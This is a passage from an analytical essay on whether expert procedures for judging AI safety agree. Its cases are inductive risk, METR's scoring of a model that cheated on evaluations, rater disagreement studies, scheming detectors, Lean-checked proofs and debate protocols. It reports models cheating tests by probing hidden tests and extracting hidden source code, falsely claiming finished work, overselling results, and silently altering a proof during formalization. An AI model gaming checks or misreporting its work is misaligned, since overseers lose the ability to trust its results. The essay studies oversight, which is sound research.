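None of this would matter much to the company's technical work if that work didn't depend on values. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientific work always does. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

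The company's decision has the same structure. Let p be the probability that the new model is scheming, L the loss from deploying a scheming model, and D the loss from holding back an honest one. Deploying has an expected cost of pL, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Deploying is the better choice when pL is smaller than (1 − p)D, which means when

p < D / (D + L).

If L is 99 times as large as D, the company should deploy only when p is below 1%. If L is 19 times as large, the threshold is 5%. Suppose two reviewers have read the same ten papers and agree that p is 3%. The reviewer who uses the first ratio rejects the model, and the one who uses the second approves it. A system trained on their verdicts would receive opposite labels, even though the reviewers agree about everything in the papers.

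Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave other people to act on those probabilities. One reason is that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. The company might tolerate a 3% chance of scheming in a model that runs on an isolated computer, but not in one that it releases to the public. The 3% estimate would be useful for both decisions, while a single verdict of "accept" or "reject" wouldn't suit both.

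This suggests using the reviewer's reported probability as the training label and letting the company apply its own threshold afterwards. The value judgment is then made in one place, where a regulator or board can see and debate it.

Rudner had already considered Jeffrey's reply, but his answer doesn't seem strong enough to defeat it. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment. He has a point, since the reviewer must decide when to stop reading and write down a number, and she should read for longer if an error would be more serious. But errors at this stage are usually less serious. Reporting 3% when another week's work would have produced 4% is a much smaller mistake than approving a scheming model. She can also report a range. And someone can be 3% confident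 in a claim without having accepted a second claim about her confidence.

In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that values also enter early in research, when scientists choose their methods and describe what they have observed. One of her cases was a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it, and her choice may reasonably depend on whether she is more worried about missing a carcinogen or raising a false alarm.

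The ten papers could contain many choices like this. Suppose one of them uses 200 transcripts, of which 4 are clearly deceptive and 10 are arguably so. The paper could report a deception rate of 2% or 7%. If it reports only one figure, the reviewer's probability will depend on a judgment she doesn't know anyone made. If it reports both, Jeffrey's division of labour still works. But ten independent two-way choices would produce 1,024 versions of the results. Nobody will read them all, so somebody has to decide which choices are worth reporting.

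### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, had to make such a choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks, records how long each would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

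GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

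| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The three rules can give different time horizons for the same set of attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving three honestly, failing three, and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards the four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so tasks of this length would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, at it under the second, and within it under the third.

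Part of the disagreement is factual. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, in which case the usual rule underestimates its skill. It may have been unable to solve others, in which case counting them as successes overestimates its skill. METR could investigate this by fixing the bugs and rerunning the tasks. It might also need to change the instructions, since it believes their exact wording can affect how often models cheat.

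Data on long tasks are also scarce. The 95% intervals for the first two estimates overlap between 13 and 40 hours, so the statistics alone don't clearly separate them. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, which makes any estimate in that range unstable.

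Even with unlimited data and no bugs, "time horizon" could mean either the length of task that a model completes within the rules or the length at which it gets the required result by any means. Both are factual quantities once defined, like the trading volumes that Gao and Xiao's agents measured in dollars or in shares. METR's usual rule is a convention for choosing between them, and keeping to it makes models easier to compare. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting its cheating as success would put it far ahead of both, but a fair comparison would have to recount the other two models' results in the same way.

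Values matter when someone has to choose which quantity to act on. A firm that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because code that passes a test by stealing the answer is useless to it. A regulator worried about models escaping from their test environments may care more that GPT-5.6 Sol could find and extract hidden files. Recording those attempts as failures could make a dangerous model look weak. How much weight to give that risk depends on how bad it would be to underestimate the model or to restrict a harmless one, as in Rudner's argument.

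So the choice of scoring rule is mainly conventional, but it becomes evaluative when a decision depends on it. The example therefore supports the pervasive view less than a 24-fold difference might suggest. METR published all three estimates and explained how it produced them, so readers can choose the one that suits their purpose. A training pipeline that required one number per model would have hidden the choice of rule.

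The difference also had little effect on METR's conclusion. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. If a company barred deployment of models with a time horizon above 100 hours and had no other evidence, the scoring of the cheating attempts would have determined whether it could deploy the model.

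### Doctors who grade the same answers

Nobody seems to have counted how many technical tasks contain a choice like METR's. Studies of raters give a rough idea of how often people disagree on tasks that mix facts with values, and sometimes why they disagree.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI systems answer medical questions. Physicians read a conversation and decide whether the system's response meets a criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), HealthBench's creators found that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and with an AI grader about as often. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgments, covering 29,511 cases. Nearly all the cases had two graders, who disagreed on 22.5% of them.

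That means they were unanimous on 77.5%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Physicians judged that the response met the criterion 77% of the time, and two graders who said "met" at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases.

Physicians hardly differed in how strict they were overall, with differences between individuals accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. One might expect larger differences if different values caused most of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas did find somewhat more disagreement about criteria with evaluative wording, as one might also expect if values were the main cause, but a model that combined the wording with the length of the criterion and of the response explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

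Their measure of evaluative wording was itself not very reliable. They asked three AI models to classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, and the models agreed only moderately. One labelled 91% of the criteria normative and another 71%. This matters for the confined view, which relies on being able to tell questions of fact from questions of value. If either figure is even roughly right, most criteria for a good medical answer involve values. Yet physicians usually gave the same verdict, so a task can depend on values without being contested.

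Missing information made a clearer difference. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They split on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

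This is encouraging for the confined view, because a developer can often supply missing context. It also suggests that labelers can agree even when the evidence is unresolved. Physicians who can't tell what is wrong with a patient may still agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty and recommend a test. But the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

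Some of the disagreement could be noise. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Values could also affect grades differently from case to case. A physician might be unusually cautious about chest pain and relaxed about headaches without being strict or lenient overall.

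### Security experts who judge the same actions

People who test computer systems for weaknesses usually agree with the client on what they may touch. When an AI agent does the testing, someone has to check whether it stayed within those limits. This looks like a technical question, because the limits are written down and everything the agent did is recorded.

In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five annotators independently reviewed 100 records of AI agents at work and marked every action they considered out of bounds. They were unanimous on 88% of individual actions. A single forbidden action puts a whole record out of bounds, and they were unanimous on only 68 of the 100 records. All five found a violation in 57 of those 68 and no violation in the other 11.

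An automated judge, also a language model, then assessed the same records. It disagreed with the annotators on one of the 68 unanimous records (about 1%) and with the majority on eight of the other 32 (25%). In all eight cases, it reported a violation that one or two annotators had also seen but the majority had not. The judge's developers had access to these records while building it, so it might do worse on new ones.

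The judge was 91% accurate overall, and nearly all of its apparent mistakes were on records where the annotators themselves disagreed, so these mistakes may not have been careless. Another five annotators might have produced a different majority on some of those records, and calling the judge's answers there errors assumes that the majority was right.

The annotation results don't show why people disagreed. An annotator could have overlooked an action in a long record, an ordinary error that a second look could fix. Or the client's limits could have been vague. Suppose the client forbids "access to internal systems" and the agent requests an internal page that the server refuses to show. Whether that counts as access is a matter of convention, and the client can settle it by adding a sentence to the rules. Until then, the annotator has to decide how strictly to read the rule, and she may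 reasonably be stricter when a breach could harm a hospital than when it could only embarrass a shop.

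## What changes when a task exceeds human verification?

Caldwell and colleagues' annotators had a complete record of each agent's actions and a written list of what it could touch, yet they disagreed about a third of the records, approximately. The reviewer of the safety assessment has much less evidence and guidance. She can't safely watch a scheming model misbehave, nobody has written down how much evidence is enough, and she may not be able to follow all ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of judgments like hers, and that people get them wrong in ways that reviewers don't notice. Their argument is the best available support for the pervasive view, although they make it for a different purpose.

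### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues take the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from a 2024 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike and treat it as a spectrum. Tasks at the fuzzy end lack clear criteria but can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people who look at the photograph agree. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Averaging many judgments can cancel out random errors, but not a tendency that all the reviewers share, such as trusting a paper more because it reports many experiments.

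*Benchmarking Real Work*, a LessWrong post about evaluating AI systems, gives two reasons why a task might be fuzzy. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to check. A programmer asked to write "elegant" code doesn't know exactly what she is aiming for, and there may be no right answer. If she is asked to write code that will still work in ten years, there is a right answer, but she can't find out today whether she has met the goal.

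Both kinds of fuzziness appear in an earlier talk by Leike (2024), *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He describes the problem as assigning yes-or-no labels without access to the true ones, and says that "the ground truth is out there somewhere". One of his examples is whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harmed anyone. That question has an answer, but letting the agent act to find out would be a bad idea. Another example is which of two responses is less offensive, and he allows that such tasks might not have one correct answer. He also points out that developers can't always pay a better expert for the label, because eventually there won't be a better expert.

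According to Bowkis and colleagues, fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. A company can improve a model's coding by training it, testing it on a benchmark and adjusting the training, but it can't safely use the same loop to find out whether the model will misbehave after deployment. Even the parts of the work that seem crisp involve fuzzy decisions. An AI agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what happens and decide what to report. The company therefore can't separate out the fuzzy part and give it to its best reviewer.

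### How relevant is a clean test result?

Researchers who can't observe misbehaviour in deployment can instead put a model in situations where it might lie, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. They can also deliberately train a misaligned model, called a "model organism", and test whether their methods detect the misalignment. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the new model.

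A detector might catch 95% of the models that researchers have deliberately built to scheme, never flag an honest one, and then pass a new model. That result is strong evidence of honesty if real scheming would look like the artificial kind, because a scheming model would have had only a 5% chance of passing. If real scheming would look so different that the detector always misses it, the result provides no evidence of honesty.

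A reviewer who puts the chance of a resemblance at 80% should give a scheming model a 24% chance of passing (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%), so the clean result cuts the odds she gives to scheming by a factor of about four. A reviewer who puts the chance of a resemblance at 30% gets 71.5%, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.4. Both accept the experiment and do the arithmetic correctly. Testing the detector on other kinds of artificial schemer could help, but they would still have to judge whether the new model resembles any of those.

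### Ten papers and one assumption

The same difficulty is worse when the company has to combine many results. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, all ten papers might assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour as that of a character the model learned to play in training. If they do, counting them as fully independent is clearly a mistake, but counting them as a single paper discards evidence. Careful people would choose something in between, and they could disagree about how much weight the ten papers should get together.

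Say that two panels have both noticed the assumption. They start with a 20% chance that the new model is scheming, and they agree about how the ten papers work:

- Each paper reports one test, which the new model passed. An honest model always passes.
- If the assumption is true, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others.
- If the assumption is false, the tests can't detect scheming, so a scheming model passes them all.

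They disagree only about the probability q that the assumption is true. The trusting panel says 99% and the doubtful panel says 80%. A scheming model would pass n tests with probability

q × (1/2)ⁿ + (1 − q),

and each panel multiplies its starting odds of scheming, 1 to 4, by this number.

| Papers read | No doubt about the assumption | Trusting panel (99%) | Doubtful panel (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
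| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 0.25% | 4.8% |

After one paper, the panels' estimates differ by less than two percentage points. After ten, the doubtful panel's estimate is almost eighteen times the trusting panel's. Under the company's 1% limit, the trusting panel approves the model and the doubtful panel rejects it.

Another ten papers of the same kind would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, and none of the papers tests that. This is a serious problem for a company with AI researchers, because they can easily produce a hundred more papers. The panels would be no closer to agreeing until somebody tested the assumption.

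These panels at least knew what the papers had in common. Bowkis and colleagues list other sources of correlation that are harder to see. The AI agents that write the papers may share weights and training data, and the human reviewers may share biases. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, papers A, B and C might each have a 50% chance of a serious flaw, with C flawed exactly when A and B are both flawed or both sound. Comparing them two at a time would show no relationship, but all three would be flawed a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

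The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed this was impossible become unreliable at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help. One is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which claims depend on which, with probabilities attached. Drawing one would help the two panels see that they differ only about the shared assumption, but they would still have to decide whether to assign it 99% or 80%. The company could instead base its assessment on a few key papers to have less to combine, but then it would have to trust whoever picks them.

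### Arguments that reviewers can't follow

Bowkis and colleagues expect that as AI systems take over more of the research, safety assessments will rely increasingly on concepts that people don't know. An AI system might support a claim with a pattern that it has learned from a vast amount of data and can't explain in familiar terms.

The company's procedures would probably each handle such an argument differently. With three months alone, the reviewer might learn the new concept or decide that it is nonsense. In a debate, one side would have to translate the concept into terms she already understands, and the other would attack the translation. A panel might defer to the one member who claims to follow the argument. The procedures could therefore lead to different verdicts, but this is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment that tests it.

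AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could correct this in seconds, but one who is used to human mistakes might not think to look for it.

### Training against one procedure

Training on approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. This can also make procedures disagree more than they did before.

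If debate and three months of study each miss ten of 100 flawed papers, and their errors are independent, then on average both miss the same one and they disagree about 18. Suppose the company then uses debate verdicts to train the AI system that writes the papers, until every flawed paper it still produces can pass a debate. Of the next 100 flawed papers, debate approves all 100 while three months of study still rejects 90, so disagreements rise from 18 to 90 even though neither procedure has changed.

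If the blind spots are identical, both procedures approve all 100 papers and the company sees no disagreement. Real procedures presumably lie somewhere in between. A high rate of divergence could therefore be a side effect of training, and a low rate could mean that no one can detect the errors anymore.

There is some evidence that models already produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in its author's experience, with AI systems overselling their work and playing down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. But somebody caught all of these cases. They make it more plausible that others went undetected,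 but don't show how many.

### From undetected error to indeterminacy

Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about error, and they assume that even probabilities have a right answer. They write that if the papers share an unknown correlation, "the true probability of scheming is much higher".

Their argument would support indeterminacy only with a further premise about evidence. Both panels have read the same ten papers, but the trusting panel is 99% sure of the assumption and the doubtful panel is 80% sure. Philosophers disagree about whether both can be reasonable. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of belief, which would mean at least one panel has misjudged the evidence, even if nobody can tell which. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows several. If permissivism is true, 0.27% and 4.8% could both be reasonable estimates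 of the risk, and further study of the ten papers would give no reason to prefer either.

Permissivism alone doesn't make a practical difference. In this example, any panel that is more than about 96% sure of the assumption will approve the model. If the evidence permits any confidence from 97% to 99%, the company can deploy without deciding which number is right. The disagreement affects the decision only if the range of reasonable opinion includes numbers on both sides of 96%. That may well be the case for a theory as new as the persona selection model, but it would need a separate argument.

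Two panels could also disagree because they define "scheming" differently, even if they knew everything about the model. Bowkis and colleagues apply the word to any model that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They note that Carlsmith's 2023 definition is narrower and covers only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model that secretly tries to make its users dependent on it, but has no plans to gain power, would be scheming only under the broader definition. The company can resolve this disagreement by deciding which behaviour it wants to rule out.

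### Proofs that nobody can read

The argument so far might suggest that divergence is simply what happens when work becomes too difficult for people. Mathematics provides a clear counterexample.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and results that it has already accepted. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, or add an extra axiom, but anyone can use Lean to list both. If the list contains nothing unexpected, the theorem follows, even if no human understands why. The reviewer, the debaters and the panel could each run the checker, and all would get the same result.

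In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down. It published a written proof and Lean code. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct, even though some of the best in the world were struggling to read it and had learned very little from it. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding.

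On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announces Lean versions of many of the proofs and promises to add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

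The release is close to a natural experiment, because the same model produced some manuscripts with a machine check and some without. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it. This resembles the example of the ten papers with a shared assumption, on a smaller scale.

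Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Neither outlet reports whether the three manuscripts had Lean versions, so we can't conclude that all the errors were in the unchecked part of the collection. But Lean would have rejected any formal proof that relied on the wrong sign. OpenAI itself withdrew the papers after the error was found, so there was apparently no remaining dispute about it.

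People are much less certain about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which make up most of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT is concerned about these. He expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who had looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, warns that acceptance will take time.

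Different procedures may also disagree about individual results. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more prominent results, the chatbot called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. One chatbot conversation is poor evidence that the result is false, but a company that used this chatbot to assist its reviewer would have labeled the result differently from one that trusted the manuscript.

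Such disagreements can last for years, even in mathematics. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a major open problem about whole numbers, in several hundred pages of unfamiliar concepts. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him and concluded that one step had a gap that could not be repaired. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory, and in 2021 a journal run by his own institute published the proof. Although everyone involved agreed on what a proof has to do, they disagreed about this one because the argument was hard to follow and they had no machine-checked version to settle whether the step was valid.

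### Does the checked theorem match the intended one?

Lean can confirm a theorem exactly as written in code, but people still have to decide whether the code means what they intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because natural numbers can't be negative. A bank that wanted to show that withdrawals never overdraw an account might write the balance as a natural number and prove that the balance minus any withdrawal is at least zero. Lean would accept the proof, but a customer with £3 could still withdraw £5.

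People can also go wrong by treating a Lean proof as confirmation of the written argument beside it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof that compiled even though the argument it was supposed to verify was wrong.

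Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. The code therefore proves a weaker claim, by a different calculation. They claim that the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is right, but not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does accurately reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

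Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't mean people will disagree about a particular translation. A theorem's statement, with the definitions it relies on, is usually far shorter than its proof. Experts can read it, argue about it and try it on simple cases, just as someone could ask what happens to the customer with £3. For Navier–Stokes, they have to make a fuzzy judgment about a fairly small amount of text, and the machine checks the proof.

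The safety assessment is harder to divide this way because nobody has an accepted formal statement of "this model is not scheming". Someone might prove that a program never writes to a certain file, but a reviewer would still have to judge how relevant that is to scheming, which is the question about proxies again.

### Difficulty, checks and criteria

"Exceeds human verification" can describe very different tasks. People may be unable to follow the work, they may have nothing outside their own judgment to confirm the answer, or they may not have agreed on what a good answer is.

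| Task | Hard for people to judge? | External check? | Agreed criteria? | Likely result of different procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this photograph contain a bus? | No | Rarely needed | Yes, though hard to write down | Agreement |
| Is this theorem true? (with a Lean proof) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreement, once people accept the formal statement |
| Is this theorem true? (with only a written proof) | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Disagreement that may last until someone finds an error or formalizes the proof |
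| Is the new model scheming? | Yes | Not before deployment | Partly | Disagreement that may outlast the decision |
| Should a chatbot give a blunt prognosis? | Yes | Only for the factual part | No | Disagreement that facts may not resolve |

The pervasive view is strongest on factual questions when a judgment is hard and there is no reliable way to check it. Reviewers will then make different mistakes and trust different assumptions, with no check to bring their conclusions back into agreement. Difficulty alone does little harm, because a reliable check can remove the errors it makes more likely, even when the work is hard to read. The lack of a check also does little harm when the judgment is easy, as with the bus.

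Developers can therefore expect procedures to keep disagreeing about facts on the difficult tasks that lack an external check. If people agree on the criteria, as in the dispute over the abc conjecture, it makes sense to keep looking for the mistake. If they don't, more checking may only confirm that each side is right by its own standard.

The pervasive view is too broad if it covers every task that people can't verify by reading, because the Navier–Stokes theorem is such a task and a proof kernel can check it. The view is much more plausible for safety assessments. The trusting panel and the doubtful panel have no kernel to run, and the company has to act on one of the two figures, 0.27% or 4.8%, before anyone finds out whether the assumption was true.

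## Can a few contested judgments decide a large question?

A disagreement about a single probability led the trusting and doubtful panels to opposite decisions. Scalable oversight protocols try to avoid asking people for judgments that large. They break a question into leaf judgments, which are small and often factual, so admissible procedures might agree on 99% of them. Because a large question can depend on a great many leaf judgments, even that much agreement may not be enough to support the confined view.

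Suppose the reviewer has spent three months on an argument that the new model is safe to deploy. It has n steps, the conclusion needs every one of them, and she accepts them all. A panel then judges the same steps. If it disagrees with her about a share d of such steps, it accepts any given one with probability 1 − d. If the disagreements are independent, it accepts the first two with probability (1 − d)² and all n with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that it rejects at least one step, and the argument with it, is

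1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

With d = 1% and n = 100, this comes to 63%, so two procedures that agree on 99% of small questions would disagree about most of the hundred-step arguments that the reviewer accepts.

| Steps in the argument | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% | Over 99.999% |

To keep the chance of disagreement on at least one step of a hundred-step argument below 5%, the procedures could disagree on only about one step in 2,000. The security experts who reviewed AI agents' actions disagreed far more often. They were unanimous on 88% of individual actions and 68% of whole records.

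Having several arguments makes rejection less likely. If the company has three arguments for deployment, each sufficient alone, the panel rejects the conclusion only if it rejects all three. With 100 steps in each and no connection between them, the chance of that is 0.634³, or about 25%. Ten such arguments would bring it down to 1%.

### Independence and redundancy

Both calculations assume that disagreements are independent, but dependence affects them differently. For example, the panel might object to every step that relies on one kind of experiment, so that many arguments contain no contested steps while others contain dozens. Depending on how the disagreements cluster, the chance that a hundred-step argument contains a contested step can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, even though d is still 1%. If clustering lowers that chance, a single long argument is safer than it would be with independent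 disagreements. But if all three arguments rely on the disputed kind of experiment, the panel will tend to reject all of them or none, and having three is hardly better than having one.

Some clustering seems likely. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. The ten papers with a shared assumption are an example of the same problem, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no good solution to it.

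Repeating judgments removes most random error. If three people each err independently on 1% of steps, their majority is wrong on only about 0.03%, and the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps falls from 63% to 3%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained with debate is safe, similarly predicts that random errors will wash out during training and identifies systematic errors as a concern. But if the reviewer and the panel disagree because long study leads people to one conclusion and group discussion to another, convening two more panels will probably just confirm the disagreement.

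The calculations also assume that the steps together imply the conclusion. The safety case sketch points out that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. One step could establish that the model isn't "scheming" in the narrow sense of seeking power, and a later step could take "isn't scheming" to mean that the model has no hidden objective of any kind. Judges who each see only one step might unanimously accept every step of an invalid argument.

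### How much of a debate does the judge have to read?

So far the panel has judged every step. In a debate, the judge sees only the part that the debaters dispute, which can be tiny. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a measure of this called debate query complexity (DQC), the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

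Their main method works on any yes-or-no question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her account or points to one gate whose output, he claims, doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then checks its output against its two inputs.

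Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, and the check takes three more. So for a function f with a circuit of s gates,

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

A circuit with 1,048,576 gates would require the judge to read 23 bits. This can't be reduced much, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits for any function that depends on all n bits of its input. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read barely helps. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors also prove that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is roughly PSPACE, which debate was already known to cover, with some extra help that depends only on the length of the input.

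These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the circuit. They also count bits rather than human judgments. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are the address of a gate, and the other three are for a check that nobody would dispute, such as whether "1 and 0" comes to 0. One of the paper's open problems is how the count changes when the judge has to consult people about their values.

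Debate saves nearly all of the judge's time and leaves fewer contested judgments to make, but it doesn't necessarily make the outcome less contested. If a debate about the hundred-step argument ended at a random step, the judge would face a contested step 1% of the time. But Bob wants to win, so if there is any step the judge might reject, a strong Bob will steer the debate to it. A reviewer and a panel judging the same debate would then disagree with probability 63%, just as if they had each judged every step.

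### When nobody can find the weak step

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may fail to find a weak step even when he knows there is one. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by breaking an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither debater can locate the flaw. An honest Bob then loses because he can't show where her argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments on debate.

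*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims, and she can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

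Unfortunately, Bob can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. Alice can rely on winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. This makes it less useful but not less safe, since an honest Bob can still win on average against false claims. (The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

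Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate stability with an example about published papers. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong or unsupportive, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and his chance of finding it might be only one in 50. Their protocol lets Bob win without finding that paper if he shows that the argument is too sensitive.

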